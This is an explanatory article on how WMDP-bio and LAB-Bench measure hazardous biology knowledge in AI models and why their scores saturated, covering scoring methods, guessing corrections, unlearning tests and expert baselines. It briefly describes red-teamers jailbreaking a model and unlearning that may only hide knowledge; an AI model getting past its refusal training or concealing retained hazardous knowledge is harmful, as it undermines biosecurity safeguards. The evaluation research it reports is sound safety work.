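# Why multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology knowledge stopped telling AI models apart

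## What these tests are and why AI developers wanted them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare AI models. Since 2024, developers and researchers have used multiple-choice benchmarks to estimate whether a language model knows things that would help someone make a biological weapon. The main one is WMDP-bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which a consortium of academics and technical consultants published in March 2024. The version now in use has 1,273 questions with four options each. The questions are proxies that test knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge, because the dangerous knowledge itself should not be published. LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released the same year, covers practical biology research, with subsets such as ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols)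 and CloningScenarios (copying and joining DNA). Leading models soon scored near or above the human experts used for comparison, and the scores no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

An invented item from ordinary laboratory work shows the format:

> A technician has one tube of yeast culture to spin in a centrifuge. What belongs in the slot on the opposite side of the rotor?
>
> A. Nothing, provided the lid is shut
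> B. An identical tube, filled with water to the same mass
> C. An identical tube, left empty
> D. A much larger tube, filled to the brim with water

Option B is the correct answer, called the key. The other three are distractors, wrong options meant to look plausible to someone who lacks the knowledge. Anyone who has used a centrifuge would pick B at once, because an unbalanced rotor shakes and can wreck the machine.

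### The search for a repeatable test

In 2023 governments and AI companies agreed on the need to check whether new models could help with biological weapons, but they had few tools for doing so. In July several companies voluntarily committed to red-teaming, in which people probe a system for harmful behaviour. Under the commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to draw on independent experts and to give significant attention to how a model could lower the barriers to developing biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

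President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023) on November 1, gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to launch an initiative on "guidance and benchmarks" for harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union declared on November 1 and 2 that they were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, called for evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. Biden's order is no longer in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer one, Executive Order 14409, as mainly concerned with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. AI developers still consider biological risk, and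 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that every frontier AI lab's safety framework refers to it in some way.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) illustrates what a check involved at the time. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who questioned its model through a secure interface without the usual monitoring and enforcement tools. The experts first had to learn how to talk to the model and how to jailbreak it, or get around its training to refuse. They found that it sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, infrequently in most areas they studied and more often in others. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, so an outsider could not repeat the exercise on another company's model. Testing the next Claude would also take the experts' time again. The company listed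 automated evaluations, which anyone with the right tooling could rerun at scale, as an important objective.

Question sets are one of several methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological safety evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Its benchmarks include both knowledge questions and agentic tasks, which the model carries out itself over a series of steps. In a controlled study, one group of people works with the model and another works without it. This comes closest to measuring what a person could do with the model's help, which is the main concern, but it is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use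 GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, mean scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI noted that cost, time and concerns about spreading dangerous information had limited the study to a size that could detect only very large effects. Developers often combine methods. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports LAB-Bench scores against a human baseline, along with small controlled studies and expert red-teaming.

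In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected that existing evaluations were "private, manual, and highly-specific". Outside researchers could not study them, and each one covered so few routes to harm that a reassuring result was little evidence about the others. The team responded with a public set of questions, originally 4,157 across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. They also wanted a way to measure unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model after training. Researchers trying out unlearning methods need a test they can run many times a day.

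The tests offer four fixed options so that a program can mark them by comparing the model's chosen letter with the correct one. Free-text answers are harder to mark automatically. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, explain that a model can word one correct idea in countless ways, and that the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent wordings are the models being tested. Experts can mark the answers instead, but OpenAI's study needed a virologist with over a decade of experience in threat assessment to do this and a second expert to confirm the marks.

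According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that making a weapon requires. On this reading, the test is most useful while models still fail it. It was never meant to show that a model is dangerous, so it reveals little about the risk from leading models once they all score well.

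### Experts, saturation and the ceiling

A percentage score is hard to interpret on its own, so testers compare it with two reference points. The lower one is the chance score, the result expected from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options. The upper one is usually an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. This baseline depends on both the conditions and the choice of specialists. A virologist with an hour and a search engine will do better than the same virologist working from memory, and a plant geneticist may not be an expert on viruses. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, warn that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

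A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high on it that further progress barely shows. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation by two conditions. The top models' scores must be too close together to distinguish statistically, and they must be near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores cluster well below that level, they call it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

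Models can outscore experts on a benchmark without saturating it. If experts score 60% and two models score 70% and 85%, both models beat the experts, and their scores are still far enough apart to rank them. Outscoring experts and saturation are easy to confuse because they can happen close together. Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 widely used text benchmarks were saturated by their definition, older ones more often than newer ones.

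Psychometricians, who study testing, have long called this problem a ceiling effect. It occurs when most test-takers answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores barely differ. If a hundred driving instructors took the learner's theory test, almost all of them would get full marks. Some would know more than others, but the test has no questions hard enough to show those differences.

### Two ways to mark an answer

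Testers score four-option questions in two main ways. Both rely on how a language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token.

In the first method, the tester gives the model the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", then takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice. Suppose that after the centrifuge question a model gives 30% to B, the right answer, 12% to A, 8% to C, 2% to D and the other 48% to the rest of its vocabulary. The tester marks it correct. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* points out that this method is lenient, because a model can be marked correct even if its most likely next token was some other word. Li and colleagues scored WMDP this way.

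In the second method, the model writes a reply and a program picks out the letter. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-to-run version of the benchmark in a public library of tests, works this way. The prompt includes an instruction to reply with the word ANSWER and a single letter, and the software computes the share of correct replies. One reason for the move to written answers is that many companies' interfaces do not provide token probabilities. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explain that this is why HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, stopped using them for MMLU. Both methods remain in use. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, uses probabilities for models with downloadable weights and written answers for closed ones.

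Scoring a model's written answers also causes problems. Claude 3 replied in whole sentences until Mai and Liang told it to answer with only a letter. On hazardous subjects a model may also refuse to answer, which scores the same as a mistake if the tester counts only correct letters. The model can't refuse if the tester instead reads the probabilities it assigns to the four options.

The two methods can give nearly the same score. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 57 subjects, Hugging Face scored the open model LLaMA-65B at 63.6% by letter probabilities and 63.7% by written letter. But they can also give very different scores. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Gemma-7b-Inst, a small model trained to follow instructions, scored 30.2% on the same test by first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers. A model trained for conversation may begin its reply with a word other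 than the answer letter, in which case its first token is a poor guide to its eventual answer.

Hugging Face also tried a variant that compares the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. LLaMA-65B fell to 48.8%, behind Falcon-40B at 52.7%, although LLaMA had led under both of the other methods. Prompts also affect scores. When Mai and Liang reran MMLU with standard prompts, Claude 2.1 scored 73.5%, compared with the 78.5% its developer had reported. Discrepancies of this size matter a great deal when the leading models are within a few points of each other and the figures come from different companies' reports, though they hardly matter when one model scores 40% and another 80%.

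### How much of a score is guesswork

Whichever method the tester uses, some correct answers are luck. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. A quarter of its guesses will succeed on average, so its expected score *s* is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (4*s* − 1)/3.

A score of 81.6% therefore implies a *k* of about 75.5%. On 1,273 questions, the model would answer about 961 from knowledge and guess at the other 312, getting 78 right by luck.

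The correction for guessing changes low scores the most. Li and colleagues report that Yi-34B, an open model, scored 76.3% on WMDP-bio before they applied their unlearning method and 30.9% afterwards. The corrected scores are 68.4% and 7.9%. Without the correction, a reader might conclude that the model had kept nearly a third of the knowledge.

School examiners used the same idea long before anyone tested a language model. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives their formula as *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1), where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of options. With four options, each wrong answer subtracts a third of a point. If the test-taker leaves nothing blank, dividing this score by the number of questions gives the *k* above.

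The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly among four equally attractive options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists several things that weaken it, including partial knowledge, a habit of favouring certain positions and the ability to rule out an option. Someone who has never seen a centrifuge will probably rule out the oversized tube and choose among the remaining three. If a model could discard one distractor on every question it did not know, a score of 81.6% would imply a *k* of only 72.4%. If it could discard two, *k* would be 63.2%. Cues in the wording of the options can have the same effect. False beliefs cause an error in the other direction, because a test-taker who holds one will confidently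 choose a distractor and do worse than chance. I would therefore not treat the 75.5% as a measurement, since it assumes that the guessing is blind.

The correction also doesn't help rank models. As Frary notes, when nobody leaves a question blank, the corrected scores are a linear transformation of the raw ones, so the order of the test-takers stays the same. For example, two models with raw scores of 81.6% and 83.1% have corrected scores of 75.5% and 77.5%. The correction increases both the gap between them and the random error in each score by a third.

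## How WMDP-bio's authors avoided printing dangerous information

A multiple-choice question published with its answer reveals a fact, so a public test of dangerous knowledge could teach that knowledge to its readers. Li and colleagues wanted questions whose answers would do little harm if published, but which a model would tend to get right only if it also knew more dangerous things.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the work with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. When Li and colleagues announced the benchmark, they said their consortium included more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners.

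### From threat models to questions

The team began with threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed and where an AI model could help. In the biology threat model, an attacker forms a plan, repeats a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and finally releases the agent. The team concentrated on agents that could cause a pandemic because it expected most of the new risk to come from advances that make these agents easier to obtain or modify.

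Biosecurity academics and consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. The questions cover six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics and easy editing, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vector research, and expanding access. Much of the set is dual-use, meaning that the knowledge serves both good and harmful ends. In the first version, for example, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions were about viral vectors, which Li and colleagues acknowledge have significant benefits for gene therapy.

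Li and colleagues left some gaps on purpose, writing that a public benchmark cannot list every area of dual-use biology. For the release stage, they relied mainly on questions about past weapons programmes and attacks, and included nothing on releasing pandemic agents. They also favoured offensive knowledge over defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures, because a developer might use the benchmark to decide what to remove from a model, and models should keep their knowledge of biosafety. Readers can't tell whether a missing subject seemed unimportant to the team or too dangerous to mention.

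### Three levels of hazard

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green, yellow and red levels. Green is general biology, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell. Red is information that would directly help someone make a weapon, such as instructions for producing a particular pathogen. Yellow, the level in between, includes expert virology and some of its laboratory techniques. WMDP-bio's questions cover yellow knowledge to estimate how much red knowledge a model has.

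The writers looked for yellow questions among the precursors, neighbours and components of red information. For comparison, suppose a restaurant wants to know whether a rival's cook could reproduce its secret chilli sauce, but doesn't want to print the recipe in the test. It could ask how chillies ferment, which the cook would have to learn first (a precursor), how to make a well-known sauce of the same type (a neighbour), or what the vinegar does (a component).

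Li and colleagues give examples from all three subjects of the benchmark. In biology, research on enhancing existing pathogens is a precursor to developing new viruses, so they expect a model that loses knowledge of this research to also lose much of what it would need to develop new viruses. In chemistry, topics such as synthesis include both mild and very sensitive questions, and the writers chose questions near the boundary between the two. In cybersecurity, a cyberweapon has several components, including a payload and a trigger, and the writers asked about the components with mainly offensive uses.

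These are expert judgements, and a model's knowledge of one topic can be a poor guide to its knowledge of a related one. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues make this objection in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (2025) to benchmarks that replace the best-known biological weapons agents with milder organisms. The public literature generally contains less about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory bacterium, but it may contain far more about the pathogen's history as a weapon. A model trained on that literature could therefore contain different information about the two organisms, and Ackerman and colleagues see no guarantee that it would contain less about the dangerous one. The objection applies only partly to WMDP-bio, which includes some questions on recognised weapons agents.

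Ackerman and colleagues avoided the problem by writing a benchmark of 1,010 open-ended prompts with no answer key, so they could name dangerous bacteria with less risk of informing anyone. Without a key, they couldn't mark replies automatically, and fifteen experts had to rate the replies of a single model. WMDP-bio needed a printed key because its authors wanted a test that any researcher could run in minutes, and that key is a large part of why they had to be cautious.

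### Review before publication

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team also asked domain experts to flag anything they considered sensitive, based on their own view of the risks, and immediately dropped whatever they flagged. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry. For those two parts, two additional experts judged whether each question contained sensitive information, a step the team called cross-checking.

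Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess the benchmark against US export controls. These include the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items and related technical data, and the Export Administration Regulations, which cover many goods and technologies with civilian uses.

Li and colleagues dropped any question that an expert flagged, so one cautious expert was enough to remove a question. This is a sensible way to decide what to publish, but it probably moved the set towards the green end of the scale, although they did not measure how far.

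### Two versions of the benchmark

The first version of the WMDP paper, from March 2024, describes 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology. The final version, which Li and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, has 3,668 questions, and 1,273 of these make up WMDP-bio. The biology part lost 247 questions (about 16%), while the other two parts together lost 242 (about 9%).

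The 247 questions the team later removed are separate from the 122 sensitive biology questions it withheld from the public. Li and colleagues had already mentioned a private set of excluded questions when they announced the 4,157-question version, before removing the 247.

Developers now use the smaller set. Meta, for example, ran all 1,273 biology questions for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The first version of the paper reported scores on a larger set, so a difference of a point or two between those scores and recent ones may be due more to the questions than to the models.

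The 3,668 questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $54 each. That covers writing and review by people whose time is expensive, and it helps explain why nobody writes a new set whenever models catch up.

### A test for removing knowledge

WMDP's second purpose is to test unlearning methods, which aim to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If that knowledge is gone, even a successful jailbreak should yield little of use.

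Li and colleagues introduced their own method, CUT, in the first version of the paper and replaced it with a related method, RMU, in the final version. Both methods change a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, while penalising changes to its activity on ordinary text. The researcher then runs WMDP to check whether the hazardous knowledge is gone, and a general test such as MMLU to check whether the model has kept its other knowledge.

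The results suggest that the boundary between green and yellow knowledge is blurred inside a model. CUT barely lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on MMLU's college biology questions, from 65.3% to 64.6%. But its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. Some of the damage was probably due to the method, because Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia text to represent the knowledge worth keeping, which gave CUT little information about which parts of virology to preserve.

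A test of unlearning does not need to be hard. It measures how far a model's score falls after unlearning, so a high starting score helps by leaving more room for a drop. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-bio in a similar way, to test whether removing dual-use biology from the training data would keep a model from ever learning it. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters only until the unfiltered one scored about 50% on the benchmark, then used the rest of their computing budget for the filtering experiments.

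The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text related to biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred. WMDP-bio was still useful for this work in 2025 because the models being compared scored far below its maximum. Saturation makes it less useful for its other purpose, measuring how much hazardous knowledge the strongest models have.

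### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues used the withheld questions to check whether the public ones were a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. If so, a model should do about as well on both sets, and unlearning should lower both scores together. The researchers tested Zephyr-7B on the two sets before and after applying RMU. Its accuracy on both was similar each time, and they concluded that WMDP was a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

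The comparison of public and private scores counts in the benchmark's favour, and few public tests of dangerous knowledge have anything like it. But it covered only one small model, Zephyr-7B, in two states, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the word "proxy" suggests. To show that the public score tracks the private one across models, Li and colleagues would have needed to test several models of different strengths, including some much stronger than Zephyr-7B.

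The private set also has only 122 questions, so a score of about 65% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 8.5 points. There could still be a moderate difference between sets with "similar" scores. After unlearning, the model scored close to chance on both sets. Equal scores near chance show that the unlearning also worked on the private questions, but they can't show that the two sets are equally hard.

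The public and private questions also came from the same process, with the same four-option format and pool of writers. If the writers tended to word correct answers in a recognisable way, a model could exploit that habit equally well on both sets. Similar scores would therefore be expected whether WMDP-bio measures hazardous knowledge well or some of the score comes from the way its questions are written. A stricter check would compare WMDP-bio with a different kind of test made by different people, such as a practical troubleshooting task.

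### The price of safe questions

Zephyr-7B scored about as well on the withheld sensitive questions as on the others, which is evidence against the simplest form of the explanation that WMDP-bio became easy because its hard questions were removed. There were also too few withheld questions to matter much. If a strong model scored 85% on the public questions and only 60% on the 122 withheld ones, restoring them all would have lowered its overall score only to about 83%.

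The larger loss probably came earlier, when the writers chose their topics. Li and colleagues describe their material on historical weapons and enhanced pathogens as already public. They say that someone with little skill could easily find online most of the knowledge in the areas chosen for the building stage. They wrote the biology questions from papers in PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. These sources show that concern for safety led the writers to favour published knowledge.

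This probably made the test easier for language models. That is an inference, but a strong one, because developers train those models on enormous amounts of published text, which gives the models the best chance to learn the facts that are safest to print.

Much of the skill in laboratory work never appears in papers. A brewing textbook gives the temperature range for a yeast culture, but an experienced brewer can also tell from the smell and foam that a batch is going wrong. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, and an attacker would need it too. On a dangerous subject, a question containing an unpublished trick of this kind would be among the first a reviewer flagged, because printing it would make the trick public.

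Withholding dangerous information only partly explains why WMDP-bio leans towards textbook facts. Experts from two organisations had to approve each question, which is hard when only one laboratory knows the answer. A four-option question also needs a settled answer that fits on a line. These rules would push a benchmark on any subject towards textbook facts.

Test writers can safely ask about obscure, practical knowledge if they avoid dangerous subjects. OpenAI did something like this with TroubleshootingBench, introduced in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Experts contributed protocols they had carried out themselves that were not available online, and the questions concern errors in physical steps, such as breaking up a tissue sample. The final set has 52 protocols with three questions each.

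Li and colleagues wanted questions that were closely related to weapons and open to everyone. Questions that are closely related to weapons and also hard to look up have to stay private, so WMDP-bio was left mostly with knowledge that was already in print. A question about ordinary tissue is hard to look up and safe to print, but it is less closely related to weapons than most of WMDP-bio.

### How to read a low score and a high score

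This design fits Li and colleagues' rule that a low score is reassuring but a high score does not prove danger. In the restaurant example, a cook who doesn't know how chillies ferment is unlikely to reproduce the secret sauce, but one who answers every question correctly may still be unable to put the steps together.

An attacker would also need materials and equipment, and one could argue that these are the main obstacle. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make them easier to obtain, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get past such obstacles. This is a good reason to test for knowledge, but a high score still doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

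*The WMDP Benchmark* suggests using the test as a first filter. A model that scored above some threshold would go on to a fuller evaluation, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts. Once every leading model scores above the threshold, they all need the fuller evaluation and the filter saves no work.

Low scores can also be misleading, especially when a developer lowers them on purpose. Li and colleagues found that after unlearning had lowered a model's score on their cybersecurity questions, further training on cybersecurity text restored it. They also acknowledge that their unlearning method, RMU, which alters only three of a model's layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

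O'Brien and colleagues found a different gap in their filtered models, which really had missed most of the relevant text in training. These models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A low score on WMDP-bio therefore reflects what a model can recall unaided, and a model with a search tool may be able to find the rest. O'Brien and colleagues add that this danger is probably limited, because anyone who can give a model a search tool could also search for the information directly.

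## When models reached expert scores, test by test

AI models outscored the experts on WMDP-bio from the day the test appeared. On LAB-Bench, the clearest cases of expert scores, on laboratory protocols and DNA cloning, date from 2025, and models still did poorly on the database questions in 2026. The common claim that models had come close to expert level on these benchmarks by 2024 therefore puts the date too late for WMDP-bio and too early for most of LAB-Bench.

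### WMDP-bio on its first day

Li and colleagues published the benchmark and its first scores in March 2024. GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly. Yi-34B scored 76.3%, and even Zephyr-7B, a much smaller model, scored 65.5%.

GPT-4 scored far lower on the other two parts of WMDP, with 59.7% on chemistry and 51.8% on cybersecurity. Later models therefore had room to improve by 40 points in chemistry and 48 in cybersecurity, but by only 18 in biology.

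The expert baseline for WMDP-bio is about 61%, a figure published about a year after the test. It appears in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's safety report for that model. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, take their human baseline from a 2025 paper by Dev and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation.

All three models scored above 61%. Zephyr-7B's 4.5-point lead is too small to rely on, because it answered the original 1,520 questions and a group's average score has its own margin of error. GPT-4's lead of more than 20 points is much too large for these factors to explain.

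A model can outscore experts on a test that is far from saturated, as GPT-4 did on the chemistry part. xAI lists an expert baseline of 43% for that part, so GPT-4 was already 17 points ahead in 2024. But it still got four questions in ten wrong, which left plenty of room to tell better models apart.

### Two years of small gains

xAI has reported WMDP scores for a series of models, most recently under the name SpaceXAI. It ran these tests without its usual safeguards, so refusals should not have lowered the scores much. The table puts GPT-4's scores from the original paper next to them.

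| Model | Date | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2024 | 81.6% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 87% | 84% | 84% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Grok 4.5 | Summer 2026 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | Summer 2026 | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports scores of about 90% on all three parts. Compared with GPT-4, that was a gain of 39 points in cybersecurity, 30 in chemistry and 9 in biology. The comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues had shortened all three parts since testing GPT-4, and because they took its answers from the probabilities of the four letters, whereas newer models can reason before they answer. Biology gained so much less because GPT-4's score there was already high. The differences in testing probably don't explain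 it, since they affect all three subjects.

Nine points is still a real improvement. GPT-4 got 18.4% of the biology questions wrong and Grok 4.20 got 9% wrong, about half as many. But all the improvement from two years of work on language models had to show up within those nine points, and one model often scored the same as the next.

Three models from two companies, released over about a year, had practically the same WMDP score. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives a score of about 87% for o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists 87% for the version of Grok 4 that the company sells to developers and 88% for the version on its website. Grok 4.1 later scored 87%.

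The latest WMDP-bio scores fell from 90.9% in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* to 90.0% in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, a difference of about a dozen questions. Between the same two models, the company's combined score on practical LAB-Bench questions rose from 71.1% to 80.7%, a gain that the WMDP-bio scores did not reflect.

Smaller and free models are not far behind. Meta tested four models with downloadable weights for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, and they scored as follows on WMDP-bio:

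- Llama 4 Maverick: 86.4%
- gpt-oss-120b: 86.3%
- Qwen3-Coder: 83.2%
- Code World Model: 78.1%

The last of these is a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about computer code. It is about the size of Yi-34B and scored about two points higher. It beat the biology experts by 17 points despite specialising in code, which suggests that their 61% was never a demanding standard for a language model.

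### What LAB-Bench asks

LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, four months after WMDP. It tests skills used in ordinary biology research and, as Ho and Berg point out, was not designed to measure dangerous abilities. Safety teams use it because someone making a weapon would need many of the same skills.

Several of its authors later wrote a harder successor. In describing what they changed, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, also explain how the original worked. It has eight subsets, all multiple-choice:

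- **LitQA2** asks about findings that a model can usually get only from one particular research paper.
- **FigQA** and **TableQA** supply a scientific figure or table as an image and ask the model to interpret it.
- **SuppQA** asks for information from the supplementary files that accompany a paper.
- **DbQA** asks for specific entries in biological databases, sometimes several at once.
- **ProtocolQA** describes a laboratory procedure that went wrong and asks how to fix it.
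- **SeqQA** covers 15 kinds of routine work with biological sequences such as DNA.
- **CloningScenarios** asks about planning and interpreting experiments that cut and join DNA, in situations taken from real projects.

Each ProtocolQA question is based on a published protocol with an error introduced by changing or leaving out a step. In a cooking equivalent, a bread recipe might be altered so that the baker mixes the yeast into boiling water. The test-taker would read that the dough never rose and have to choose which step to change. The right answer is to let the water cool first, because boiling water kills yeast.

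These subsets test different things. A model can answer the bread question from general knowledge and some reasoning, but it can't deduce an entry in a database it has never seen. A claim that models are at expert level on LAB-Bench therefore means very little without the name of the subset.

### Protocols: level with the experts in 2025

ProtocolQA was very difficult for models when it came out, according to Laurent and colleagues. The expert baseline is 79%. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 78%, AI Frontiers reported. The subset has only 82 questions, so o3 was about one question short of the experts.

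xAI reported 76% for Grok 4 and 79% for Grok 4.1, which matched the experts in November 2025. Grok 4.20 scored 79% again five months later. All four scores lie within about three questions of one another.

Oddly, progress slowed at almost exactly the human score. This may be a coincidence, or some of the remaining questions may have disputable answer keys or omit information needed to answer them. In that case, 79% would be close to the highest score a person or model could reasonably get, and a model that matched the experts would also have saturated the test.

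### Cloning: from well below to above

On CloningScenarios, by contrast, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 scored 45% and 46%, below the expert baseline of 60%. Grok 4.20 reached 67% in April 2026.

xAI nevertheless wrote in the Grok 4.20 card that the model performs worse than humans on this subset. The table in the same document shows the opposite. The sentence is nearly identical to one in the Grok 4.1 card, where it was true, so the company probably carried it over without updating it.

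Other developers' models reached expert scores on CloningScenarios before xAI's. Laurent and colleagues write that scores on the subset have risen steadily past human level, citing two reports from November 2025, one of them Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In the same month, xAI reported 46% for Grok 4.1. CloningScenarios could still distinguish between different companies' leading models when WMDP-bio could not distinguish Grok 4.1 from its predecessor.

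### Figures, papers and databases

On FigQA, where the experts scored 77%, Grok 4 scored 29% and Grok 4.1 scored 34%. Grok 4.20 scored 66%, an improvement that xAI attributes to training on images as well as text. Low scores on this subset may therefore reflect trouble reading figures, such as the axis of a graph, more than a lack of biology knowledge.

LitQA2 scores depend heavily on whether the model can look things up. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta ran LitQA2 once without help and once with a tool that searched a library containing all the papers the questions were based on. The tool raised scores sharply, and LitQA2 was the only LAB-Bench subset in the report on which any of the four models reached the expert baseline. The search was easier than the ones researchers normally do, because the library was certain to contain the right paper.

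Without such help, all four models scored below the experts on every LAB-Bench subset that Meta tried, including ProtocolQA and SeqQA. The same models beat the experts on WMDP-bio by 17 to 25 points.

DbQA has stayed difficult the longest. It was among the hardest subsets in 2024, when most models had little access to search tools, and in May 2026 Laurent and colleagues reported that it was still difficult for current models. Search tools help only so much. In the group's harder version of the subset, for instance, a model has to navigate a specialised database, choose among several similarly named items and extract one exact value. There are far too many entries for a model to have picked them all up by chance, and developers can't easily train it to memorise them.

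The claim about 2024 holds for parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues mention several cases of near-saturated or superhuman scores on individual subsets, sometimes by systems built for the purpose. Their references for this include two publications from December 2024, OpenAI's system card for o1 and one on training AI agents to use tools for scientific tasks.

The next table compares the four tests that have both a published expert baseline and a series of dated scores.

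| Test | Expert baseline | Early score | First score at or above experts | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio | 61% | 81.6% (GPT-4, March 2024) | At release, March 2024 | 90.0% (Grok 4.6, summer 2026) |
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 78% (o3, April 2025) | 79% (Grok 4.1, November 2025) | 79% (Grok 4.20, April 2026) |
| CloningScenarios | 60% | 45% (Grok 4, 2025) | By November 2025 | 67% (Grok 4.20, April 2026) |
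| FigQA | 77% | 29% (Grok 4, 2025) | Not reached by these Grok models | 66% (Grok 4.20, April 2026) |

Most of these scores come from one company, whose models were not always the best at these tasks. The LAB-Bench dates are therefore the latest plausible ones, and another developer's model may have passed the experts some months earlier. In June 2025 Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench largely saturated, though that judgement fits some of its subsets much better than others.

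### How good the expert baselines are

xAI gives the baselines for WMDP-bio and LAB-Bench as single numbers, without stating how much the experts earned for taking part, how long they had, whether they could search the internet or whether they answered questions outside their own field. It does warn that they probably underestimate experts who have experience with the particular subject of a question.

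This matters a lot for WMDP-bio because the test is broad. Its six topics range from the history of bioweapons programmes to viral vectors for gene therapy, and hardly anyone is an expert in all of them. Suppose six specialists, one for each topic, each scored 90% on their own topic and 55% on the other five. If every topic had the same number of questions and every specialist answered all of them, their average would be 61%, the same as the published baseline. A model that scored 81.6% would easily beat that average, but it could still know less about each topic than the specialist in it.

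These numbers are invented, and the real experts may have been weaker or stronger than in this example. We can't tell which from an average of 61%. A broad test of recall suits language models because they are trained on text about all six topics, while scientists build careers on knowing one topic very well.

The human baseline for CloningScenarios may be too low for a different reason. Laurent and colleagues report that models have passed the human score, but they repeat a warning that the human evaluation on this subset had limitations, and they note that many of the questions are easier with specialised software. A biologist planning a cloning experiment normally uses a program that shows where each enzyme will cut the DNA and what the joined pieces will look like. Doing this by eye on a long sequence is slow and error-prone.

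Multiple-choice questions also let a tired or hurried person guess instead of working out the answer. If biologists worked carefully through 54% of a set of four-option questions, got 90% of those right, and guessed blindly at the rest, they would score about 60% overall. That baseline would reflect their patience as much as their skill. Boredom doesn't affect a model's score, so the comparison is fair only if the people had enough time and a good reason to use it.

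The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a 2025 test of practical virology troubleshooting, has a more informative expert baseline. The experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own sub-areas, and according to Ho and Berg they averaged 22.1%. According to AI Frontiers, none of them had helped write or review the questions they were given.

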